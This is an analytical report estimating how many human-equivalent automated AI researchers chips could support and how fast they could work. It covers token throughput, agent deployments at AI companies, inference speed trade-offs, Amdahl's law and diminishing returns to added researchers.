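| Estimate | Tokens per second | At 6,000 tokens per human-hour | At 100,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4's training chips | 3 million | 1.8 million | 11,000 to 110,000 |
| Lower bound from Davidson's colleague | 23 million | 14 million | 83,000 to 830,000 |
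| Dean, early 2027 | 69 million | 41 million | 250,000 to 2.5 million |
| Aschenbrenner, half of 30 million chips | 139 million | 83 million | 0.5 to 5 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 in 2025 | 220 million | 132 million | 0.8 to 8 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 258 million | 155 million | 0.9 to 9 million |

The throughputs are all within a factor of about eleven of each other, except Davidson's, which covers only the chips that trained one model. At the measured rates, the estimates for 2025 and later give between 250,000 and 9 million human-equivalents, still far more than the number of people who do AI research. Epoch puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

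### Agents now at work in AI companies

By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish how many agents they run. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that around 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering work at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. That is one agent for every 3,300 of Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents, although the two units are different.

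In the same disclosure, Anthropic reports analysing more than a billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about once every 80 seconds (own arithmetic). Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, assumes that an agent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips produces about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents produce around a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, an Anthropic agent would write 80,000 tokens for every decision. More likely, the agents write more slowly or spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish.

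Lermen's example also shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of human-equivalents. His 10,000 agents equal 6 million human-equivalents if an hour of human work takes 6,000 tokens, but only 36,000 if it takes 1 million tokens (own arithmetic).

OpenAI measures running time instead of the number of agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Before June, total agent time was still below total human time. The mid-August figure is about 25 hours, equivalent to roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work (own arithmetic). Anthropic's count probably includes idle agents, and neither company has published enough detail to convert one measure into the other.

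OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures imply an average of at least $940. If they cover the same people and days as the running time, an hour of agent time costs at least $38 at list prices, over 200 times Aschenbrenner's 18 cents. His budget of $15 million an hour would buy about 400,000 such agents (own arithmetic). OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and an agent may do more than an hour of human work in an hour, so the number of human-equivalents could be several times higher.

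Google has published how many tokens its products process, but not how many agents it runs internally. Epoch AI cites Google's total of 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and treats it as comparable to its own estimate for GPT-5. But Google counts tokens "processed", which may include text that the models only read.

Most of these agents work under close direction. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and none had reached level 5. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the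 agents' output there was high-level planning.

### Why an agent is not yet a researcher

The 2024 calculation assumes an AI that can do a researcher's whole job, from choosing the question to interpreting the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do most of that job when given the question. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed what it produced.

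Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each had $3,000 for tokens, separate credits for chips to run experiments, and web access. Each could also delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The researchers fixed a software fault, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, but gave no advice on the research.

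The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired the computing environment when it failed, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced finished papers with code to reproduce the results. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with hypotheses close to the human authors' but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and settled for weaker, mostly negative results. The agent studying personas had set aside about 42 hours to explore different approaches but committed to one after five. The reviewer of the other paper objected that the agent had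 concluded no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

More tokens would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their token budgets unused. An AI reviewer that the researchers had set up rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

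Greenblatt warns that human-equivalents are hard to interpret before an AI matches people at everything, and that applies here. The agents may have done weeks of engineering work in six days, but they made almost no progress on the questions, so the headcount depends on which part of the job one counts.

The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers. They point out that agents have outperformed experts on narrower research tasks with a measurable goal, such as speeding up the training of a small model, and that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is of that kind.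 If most of it is, the agents now running are closer to being researchers than the two rejected papers suggest.

Kirgis and colleagues note that if an AI can judge research reliably, companies could use its judgments to train agents to do better research. The researchers could not tell whether the AI reviewer that gave these warnings was reliable, because it never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

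Until such a judge exists, people have to judge the agents' work, and their time limits how many agents a company can use well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that checking code by hand is already the constraint at Anthropic. Lermen calculates that 1,000 people reading 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of what his 10,000 agents would write.

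## How fast each copy can work

When each step of research depends on the last, a few fast copies finish sooner than many slow ones. Situational Awareness claims that a company could raise its automated researchers from about 5 to about 100 times human speed by running "only" 1 million of them. At 100 times human speed, a copy does a year of a person's thinking in less than four days. Aschenbrenner took the rate at which copies can be traded for speed from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who calculated it in 2022 from the specifications of Nvidia's A100.

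### Why a faster copy costs more

To produce one token, the chips pass the text through the model's layers in order. In each layer they multiply a list of numbers representing the latest token by large tables of weights. Each multiplication uses the result of the one before, so they have to run one after another. Steinhardt counts about two per layer, or 160 for Chinchilla, the DeepMind model behind the scaling laws. Adding chips doesn't remove any of the 160 steps, but several chips can share each one.

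His worked example is a small model that does 16 multiplications, each using a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, on a single A100. If the chip handles one text at a time, it spends about 330 microseconds (millionths of a second) loading weights from memory and 1.6 microseconds on arithmetic, so its processors are idle more than 99% of the time. With 256 texts in a batch, loading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400, so the processors are fully busy and each multiplication takes about 25 microseconds.

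Steinhardt then cuts each table into four squares and gives one to each of four chips. The multiplication now takes about 6 microseconds. The operator uses four times as many chips, but every copy runs four times as fast, so the same amount of work costs no more than before.

Splitting a model across more chips becomes less efficient when each chip's square of weights is too small to keep its processors busy. A chip that holds a square of m by m weights and a batch of b texts does arithmetic in proportion to m × m × b, but the data it moves grows only with m × m and m × b. Halving both m and b cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data traffic only to a quarter. If the arithmetic and the data traffic took equal time before, the chip now has to wait for data. The step takes a quarter of the old time, and the processors work for half of it.

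With squares and batches k times smaller, the step finishes k² times sooner and each chip does useful work for 1/k of the time. The model is now spread over k² times as many chips, which together serve a batch k times smaller, so each text takes up k³ times as many chips as before. For a fleet of fixed size, this means:

copies ÷ k³, speed of each copy × k², total output ÷ k

### The estimate of 0.7 milliseconds

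Steinhardt's formula gives about 1 microsecond as the shortest multiplication that keeps an A100 fully busy. He assumed that real processors reach 30 to 50% of their rated speed, and he added about 1.5 microseconds of latency, the fixed delay before any data arrives. One multiplication then takes 4 or 5 microseconds, and 160 take about 0.7 milliseconds. A copy at that pace would write about 1,400 tokens a second (own arithmetic). He notes that a person takes around 250 milliseconds to read one word.

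One limit he named is latency, which doesn't shrink when the squares do and may grow, because a network has more trouble routing many small pieces. He left latency out of the trade-off, so the k² rule holds only until latency takes up most of each step. Another limit is attention, because each text has its own history and the chips can't share the memory traffic of reading it across a batch.

The groups of chips also become very large. For models of that period, Steinhardt's scheme needs 512 to 2,048 A100s working on one batch. At k = 5, it would need 25 times as many, or 13,000 to 51,000 chips that exchange results every few microseconds (own arithmetic).

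Newer chips don't necessarily allow shorter steps. When memory is the limit, the shortest efficient step grows with the square of a chip's computing speed and falls with the cube of its memory bandwidth. An H100 calculates about three times as fast as an A100, but its memory is less than twice as fast, so it needs larger squares to stay fully used and its shortest efficient step takes about twice as long (own arithmetic).

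### Checking the figure of 1 million copies

Aschenbrenner sets k at about 5, so each copy becomes 25 times faster and the number of copies falls 125-fold. At that setting, 100 million copies working at 5 times human speed would become 800,000 copies at 125 times human speed, or roughly 1 million at 100 times.

But his 100 million are human-equivalents, not copies. At 5 times human speed, they are 20 million copies, which k = 5 reduces to 160,000. The table shows the result for other values of k (own arithmetic).

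| k | Copies | Speed of each, times human | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 5 | 100 million |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 20 | 50 million |
| 3 | 740,000 | 45 | 33 million |
| 5 | 160,000 | 125 | 20 million |
| 10 | 20,000 | 500 | 10 million |

The published figure is also inconsistent with the rule it is based on. The rule implies that the fleet should lose four fifths of its output at k = 5, but the figure leaves the total at 100 million human-equivalents.

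The mistake does little to weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, which only requires the number of human-equivalents to be large. Twenty million is still about 67,000 times a staff of 300 (own calculation).

His starting speed is a bigger problem. He bases the figure of 5 times human speed on GPT-4's speed at release. If a person works at 100 tokens a minute, that is about 8 tokens a second. Steinhardt's model gives 1,400 tokens a second at reasonable efficiency with no penalty, about 170 times as many (own arithmetic). OpenAI may have run GPT-4 slowly by choice, since readers need only about 10 tokens a second, and faster copies would then have taken almost no extra compute. But if something outside Steinhardt's model was slowing the chips, his exchange rate was too generous.

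### What latency does to the trade-off

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* supports the less generous reading. In 2025, Epoch built a model that splits each round of work into arithmetic, memory traffic, network traffic and latency, and searches for the arrangements of chips that give the most speed at each cost. Without latency, the model gives the same result as Steinhardt's, in which each doubling of the cost per token makes the copy four times faster, indefinitely. Including latency puts a limit on this trade, which Epoch considers crucial to understanding why companies don't serve models much faster.

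Nvidia's standard software for combining results across a machine's eight H100s takes about 30 microseconds even for a single byte, while Steinhardt allowed 1.5 microseconds. If each of his 160 multiplications needed one such exchange, the exchanges alone would take 4.8 milliseconds per token, and no copy could write more than about 200 tokens a second at any price (own arithmetic). Epoch AI later had to add 5 milliseconds to every round in its throughput model, which implies nearly the same limit. Better software could shorten these delays, so 200 tokens a second isn't a physical limit.

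Each matrix multiplication also takes a minimum time on the chip. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest one, and about 100 for one large enough to use the processors well. At 100 microseconds each, a model with 200 multiplications in a row takes at least 20 milliseconds per token, or at most 50 tokens a second. Steinhardt's 1 microsecond is below the 4.5-microsecond minimum. His 0.7 milliseconds per token might be possible, but only with chips that are idle most of the time.

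Epoch's model also yields two rough rules for how fast a company can serve an AI model. Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights runs half as fast. Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Bandwidth per chip rose from 3.3 terabytes a second on the H100 to 8 on the Blackwell generation, which by this rule makes a copy only about a third faster (own arithmetic).

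Speculative decoding helps more, because it spreads the latency as well as the loading of weights over several tokens. Epoch estimates that it can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost.

### What companies sell

In May 2026, Epoch AI spot-checked the speeds that customers were getting. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 to 60, though these figures change a lot over time. These speeds are 18 to 36 times that of a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute (own arithmetic), but far below 1,400 tokens a second.

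Companies now also sell faster versions of the same models at published prices. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists up to 2.5 times as many output tokens a second with no change to the model's abilities, though the first token doesn't arrive much sooner. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same 2.5-fold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol and guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens a second.

Under Steinhardt's rule, running a model k² times as fast costs k times as much per token, so running it 2.5 times as fast should cost about 1.6 times as much. The table compares the rule's predicted prices, which we calculated ourselves, with four offers.

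| Offer | Speed-up | Price, times standard | Price by Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The first row is from Willison's *Claude* (2026), which reported a price of $150 per million output tokens, compared with the usual $25. For Opus 5, Anthropic charges $50 in fast mode, and *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, lists a standard price of $25. The rates for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, come from OpenAI's *Speed* and are in credits, not dollars.

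Every offer costs more than the rule predicts, as one would expect if latency takes up part of each step. But a company can also charge extra simply because some customers are in a hurry. The premium on Anthropic's Opus models fell from six times the standard price to two times within months, which suggests that much of the original price was markup.

The Opus 5 rate gives a rough correction to the figure of 1 million copies. If each 2.5-fold gain in speed always doubled the price of a token, going from 5 to 100 times human speed would make a token about 9.6 times as expensive, compared with 4.5 times under Steinhardt's rule. The 100 million human-equivalents would shrink to about 10 million, or roughly 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed (own arithmetic). No company has shown that the rate holds over such a large range on ordinary chips.

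OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens. The price falls to $25 for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, and rises to $100 for fast mode. A research company faces the same choice with its own chips. It could run routine work in slow, cheap batches and keep the fast copies for whatever is holding up the rest.

Switching a copy between fast and standard speed in the middle of a task takes a lot of extra computation, though. Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so the chips have to process part or all of the conversation again after a switch.

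### Chips built for speed

Cerebras makes a processor from a whole wafer of silicon, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. It keeps memory next to the computing cores, which avoids much of the data movement that slows ordinary chips. Groq also builds chips for fast output. For a long time these machines ran mostly small and medium-sized models.

In February 2026, OpenAI released a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). Much of that speed came from making the model smaller, which also lowered its quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reported that it scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of programming work at the command line, while the full model scored 77.3%. In May, Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, which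 has a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*. Epoch measured about 35 tokens a second for the model on the service run by its developer, Moonshot.

In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says this involves no loss of quality, though Cerebras is selling the hardware. If a person works at 100 tokens a minute, 750 tokens a second is 450 times human speed (own arithmetic). In September, Cerebras and the startup Gimlet Labs announced a plan to reach 3,000 tokens a second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*.

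So the latency that limits Nvidia's chips does not limit every chip, and two years after Aschenbrenner wrote, it was possible to run at 100 times human speed by his measure. But few copies can run that fast. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says that capacity is limited and that OpenAI chooses which customers get access. OpenAI also said in February that graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, still produce the cheapest tokens for general use. Nearly all of the tens of millions of A100-equivalents in the headcount are slower chips.

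### Would better methods make copies 10 to 100 times faster?

Aschenbrenner expects Steinhardt's trade-off to matter less than the 10- to 100-fold speed-up that the automated researchers would find themselves. His precedent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was measured at about 6 times the speed of GPT-4 Turbo. He puts it at 10 times the speed of the original GPT-4 because GPT-4 Turbo was itself faster than the original.

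But Flash only matched a year-old model, and it was not Google's best. This precedent shows that a company can run last year's abilities ten times faster. Codex-Spark is a similar case, with a larger loss of quality. By Epoch's square-root rule, a model that runs 10 times faster on the same chips must have about 1/100 as many weights, and one that runs 100 times faster must have 1/10,000 as many (own arithmetic). Shrinking a model 100-fold without making it worse would be very hard, although several improvements together could have the same effect.

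The speed of the best models rose much more slowly. Aschenbrenner assumed 8 tokens a second for GPT-4, and the best models ran at 30 to 60 in May 2026. That is a gain of about four to seven times in three years (own arithmetic), and part of it came from better chips. Companies seem to have used most of their efficiency gains to run more capable models. Human researchers have therefore not produced a tenfold speed gain at the frontier in a year. This doesn't test Aschenbrenner's forecast, which is about what millions of automated researchers would find, and those don't exist yet.

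Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* makes the strongest case for much higher speeds. He starts from a demonstration in which a Cerebras machine ran a 70-billion-weight model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. He would not be surprised if that task could take 10 milliseconds, 150 times less. He suggests several methods, including building the weights into the chip's circuits, using fewer and wider layers, and making the vocabulary so much larger that a whole program takes only a handful of tokens. He would also compress the model's reasoning, which he considers wasteful.

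None of his methods requires new physics. But building a chip for one set of weights takes many months, so it would suit a model that a company plans to use for a while. During an intelligence explosion, the best model would be out of date before the chip arrived. Shorter reasoning and larger vocabularies, which reduce the number of tokens a task needs, don't have this problem.

### Tokens per human-hour also set the speed

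A copy that writes quickly still works slowly if it has to write a great deal. Its speed relative to a person is

speed = tokens per second × 3,600 ÷ tokens per human-hour

Aschenbrenner's figure of 6,000 tokens per human-hour therefore affects both the headcount and the speed. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes 126,000 tokens an hour, 21 times as many as he assumes a person thinks. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 output tokens, the low end of the range measured for GPT-5, the copy needs 48 minutes. If it takes 1 million, the copy needs about 8 hours and is slower than the person. The table shows how long a copy takes to do an hour of human work (own arithmetic).

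| Tokens per second | At 6,000 tokens per human-hour | At 100,000 | At 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aschenbrenner's GPT-4) | 12 minutes | 3.3 hours | 33 hours |
| 35 (a leading model, May 2026) | 3 minutes | 48 minutes | 8 hours |
| 88 (the same with a 2.5-fold fast mode) | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras) | 8 seconds | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 3,000 (planned) | 2 seconds | 33 seconds | 6 minutes |

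If an hour of human work equals 100,000 tokens, a copy working 100 times as fast as a person requires about 2,800 tokens a second. Even the 30-fold speed in *AI 2027* requires about 830 tokens a second, more than Ultrafast provides (own arithmetic).

The last two columns may be too pessimistic. The measured range may include text the model only read, and chips read much faster than they write. The RE-Bench agents wrote about 62,000 tokens per hour of their runs, which takes half an hour at 35 tokens a second (own arithmetic). A model can also explore several lines of reasoning at once. Making ten attempts of 100,000 tokens each and keeping the best uses 1 million tokens, but ten copies working in parallel finish in 48 minutes rather than 8 hours. The time depends on how many tokens must be produced one after another, and nobody has published that number for research work.

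These figures make it less plausible that AI researchers could do a year's work in a few days. On ordinary chips in 2026, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work is only about as fast as a person, not counting any time it spends waiting.

### Waiting for programs to run

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the time. If a researcher spends a share w of the working time waiting and thinks s times faster than before, the whole job becomes faster by

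gain = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose a person's project takes ten hours, eight of them thinking and writing code and two waiting for programs to finish. An automated researcher that thinks 100 times faster does the eight hours of work in just under five minutes. The programs still take two hours, so the project takes about 2 hours and 5 minutes, which is 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times faster. The table shows the speedup for other shares of waiting time (own arithmetic).

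| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 |

A researcher who thinks 100 times faster can work ten times faster overall only if waiting took up at most about 9% of the original time. If waiting took up more, extra serial speed is mostly wasted. When it took up a fifth, going from 10 to 100 times human speed raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8 times, and by Steinhardt's rule it cuts the fleet's output to less than a third (own arithmetic).

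The companies that sell fast models already run into this. When OpenAI estimated how long coding tasks take with Codex-Spark, it added up the time for writing output, reading input, running tools and sending data over the network. Only the writing, and to some extent the reading, speeds up with the model. If tools took a fifth of a task's time at standard speed, Ultrafast's 14-fold gain on the rest would make the whole task about 3.9 times faster (own arithmetic). While developing Spark, OpenAI found that the model's speed was only part of the problem, and it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for work where a person is waiting for the answer.

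Waiting time can also be cut, because an experiment can start before the results it depends on are in. If each experiment in a chain of three has two plausible results, a company can run the first experiment and every possible follow-up at once. That takes seven experiments instead of three, but they finish in the time of one. The number of experiments rises quickly with the length of the chain. Ten such steps take 1,023 experiments (own arithmetic), all of which need scarce computing power.

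He concedes that the automated researchers might end up "waiting for their jobs to finish", and most of his replies replace experiments with thought. A company could have 1,000 copies spend a month's worth of work checking an experiment before starting it, or train them to predict from the first 1% of a run whether the rest is worth completing. These replies depend on the copies' speed. At 100 times human speed, a working month of checking takes under two hours. An agent on ordinary chips that needs 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work would take more than five days (own arithmetic), so running a short experiment would be quicker than checking it first.

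The longest waits are for the large training runs that turn better methods into a better model. Aschenbrenner estimates that each takes months and expects only a handful during the year of the explosion. He suggests that the company could use one of its five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to finish a run in days. With a tenfold gain, a three-month run would take about nine days on the same chips (own arithmetic), but the company first has to find that gain through experiments, which also take time.

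## How research output grows when researchers are added

The most promising projects at a company already have someone on them, so each researcher it adds usually contributes less than the one before. The company Aschenbrenner describes would add millions of researchers, so its output would depend heavily on how quickly each addition's contribution shrinks.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists who study how new ideas arise, among them Charles Jones, describe the losses with one number. It is called the parallelization exponent and written λ (lambda):

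effective research input = number of researchers^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the effective research input. If λ is 0.5, the input grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers give only ten times the input, and each contributes a tenth as much on average. One cause of a λ below 1 is duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". In a patent race, for example, several firms do the same research, each hoping to finish first, and the losers' work adds little.

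The table shows how much effective input rises when the staff grows by a given factor (own arithmetic).

| λ | 100 times the staff | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.7 | 25 | 630 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 40 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.17 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The bottom row matches Aschenbrenner's supposition that a million times more research effort makes progress only ten times faster. He attributes most of the shortfall to a shortage of computing power for experiments, so the λ he has in mind must be higher than 0.17.

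### Where the values come from

To measure λ properly, an economist would need several identical companies with the same computers but different staff sizes. Economists have only historical data, in which the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas rose together. If a field doubles its staff every ten years and its progress stays steady, λ could equally well be 1, with ideas becoming twice as hard to find each decade, or 0.5, with ideas becoming 1.4 times as hard to find (own arithmetic).

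*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats growth as the number of researchers times the productivity of each. This implies a λ of 1, so any loss from crowding counts as a fall in productivity. Economists who pooled many published estimates found fairly strong diminishing returns to added research effort, but that evidence comes from human research.

Forecasters choose the exponent for AI research by judgment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3, which they intend as a harsh penalty, for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. It seems reasonable for the exponent to fall with size, since a few hundred people can each take a separate problem and a hundred thousand probably can't. Another harsh value in use, 0.4, is based on someone's recollection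 of software engineering studies.

Going from a staff of 300 to 83 million researchers is a 277,000-fold increase, which raises effective input about 6,400-fold if λ is 0.7 and about 43-fold if it is 0.3. The two guesses for λ give results that differ by a factor of 150, almost as much as the estimates of how many tokens equal an hour of research. But a low λ also makes errors in the headcount matter less. If 83 million is a hundred times too high, effective input is 25 times too high at a λ of 0.7 but only four times too high at 0.3 (own arithmetic).

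### One fast researcher or many slow ones

The exponent applies to the number of copies, not to their speed. A copy that thinks 100 times faster has no colleagues to brief and doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so it provides 100 times the input. A hundred copies at human speed provide only ten times the input if λ is 0.5. The two effects combine as

effective research input = speed of each copy × number of copies^λ

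This leaves out the time copies spend waiting for experiments, which limits the gain from speed under Amdahl's law.

A company can use the formula to decide when to trade copies for speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, dividing the number of copies by k³ makes each one k² times faster, so effective input changes by a factor of k^(2 − 3λ), which is an increase whenever λ is below two thirds. With a λ of 0.5 and Aschenbrenner's k of 5, the fleet produces a fifth as many tokens but 2.2 times the effective research input. At Anthropic's fast-mode price for Claude Opus 5, which is higher than the rule implies, the trade raises effective input only if λ is below 0.57 (own arithmetic). Fast copies are the better choice under most of the guesses above, though not at 0.7.

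Greenblatt and Lifland make the case for speed without a formula. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power for research, equal to 10 million H100s running for a year, but different amounts of time and labour. The chips-per-person row is this report's own calculation.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
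| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | the median at a leading AI company | the usual mixture | the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated research. It has 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 50 times as fast as a person, so each gets 50 years of working time in a calendar year. SlowCorp is a company whose people work 50 times slower than real people.

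Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that if losing that much speed, staff and talent slows research at least tenfold, gaining as much should accelerate it by a similar factor. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp hardly faster has to explain why extra speed stops helping at exactly the speed human researchers happen to work.

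By the formula above, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, a factor of 50 from speed multiplied by 3.2 from numbers at a λ of 0.3 (own arithmetic). Even for Greenblatt, then, most of the extra labour is lost because computing power stays the same. He also relies on experiments needing less computing power. He assumes that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, a company could train a model of roughly GPT-4's quality in 15,000 H100-hours. A researcher with one H100 for 50 years could do at most 29 such runs (own arithmetic).

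The two comparisons might not mirror each other, for two reasons. People get more done in a year than in 52 separate weeks, because they need time to get started, and Greenblatt accepts that this makes SlowCorp's week look worse than it should. A company may also have balanced its spending on staff and chips, so that losing most of one would hurt far more than having a hundred times as much of it would help. Greenblatt doubts that this second effect matters much, because the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers have kept finding uses for it.

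In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one commenter replied that the scarce resource is experiments near the scale of the largest models, and that the number of such experiments did not grow with computing power. If results from small experiments don't carry over to large models, AutomatedCorp's researchers would have little to test for most of their 50 years. Others objected that the comparison unfairly handicaps SlowCorp, because today's research methods suit a company with a few thousand chips per person, and a field that had always had 625,000 per person would have automated much more of its work.

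That second objection weakens the argument, because some of SlowCorp's failure would come from the sudden change and not from slowness. The objection about large experiments weakens it more, because it would explain why extra speed could be worth little now even though it was worth a lot in the past. Neither side has measurements, and Greenblatt presents his numbers as intuitions.

### What copies have that colleagues lack

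All the published exponents come from human organisations or from guesses based on them. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that AI copies would lose less efficiency than people do as their numbers grow. Copies of one trained researcher would need no onboarding and would have no office politics. They could also share context, perhaps by reading each other's internal states instead of exchanging text, and each could learn from every experiment the others ran.

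Copying a trained AI researcher removes the need to train each newcomer, which is one reason for Brooks's law. Duplicated work is a harder problem, and copying may make it worse. The members of a human research group differ in education and taste, while copies start with the same weights and, if the company has onboarded only one of them, the same experience. A thousand groups of copies could repeatedly arrive at the same few insights. Greenblatt and Lifland mention that AIs could each match the best human and still do worse as a group because they lack variety, but they assume that someone has solved this problem.

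Copies also have to read the context they share. If each copy writes one page a day for its colleagues and reads all of theirs, ten copies read 90 pages a day in total and a thousand copies read 999,000 (own arithmetic). A coordinator who summarises the pages reduces the reading but loses some of the content. Copies might avoid some of the reading by exchanging internal states directly.

### Bradbury's objection

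Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with what he calls perhaps the most compelling counterargument he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics do machine learning research, while perhaps a thousand people at the leading companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. If extra research effort speeds up progress so much, the academics should contribute more. Bradbury's explanation is that academics lack computing power, which the automated researchers would also be short of.

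A low λ accounts for some of the gap even if chips are not scarce. If 30,000 equally good academics joined the thousand company researchers, a λ of 0.5 would make total input 5.6 times as large, not 31 times. With 3,000 academics, it would only double (own arithmetic).

Aschenbrenner replies that only thousands of academics are good enough to count, which probably isn't substantially more than the companies' own staff. He also says that academics work on the wrong things, since until recently the vast majority did not study large language models at all. Those who now study them lack the detailed knowledge that companies have built up about training leading models, so they can't tell which problems matter, and they often compare their methods with badly tuned alternatives. Finally, he argues that academics are much worse than automated researchers would be, because they can't work at 10 or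 100 times human speed, read every paper, spend ten years checking each line of code, or copy themselves.

The replies about topics and knowledge are the strongest, because neither handicap would apply to copies inside a leading company. But they don't show that Bradbury is wrong. Academics lack chips, inside knowledge and the right topics, so we can't tell from their small contribution which of these holds them back. The last reply assumes that speed and diligence can substitute for computing power, which is much of what is in dispute.

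A better test would compare groups that differ only in their chips. The closest evidence Aschenbrenner offers is a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but did not progress much faster. If true, this suggests that chips alone don't determine the pace of progress, but it is weak evidence of what a vast number of researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

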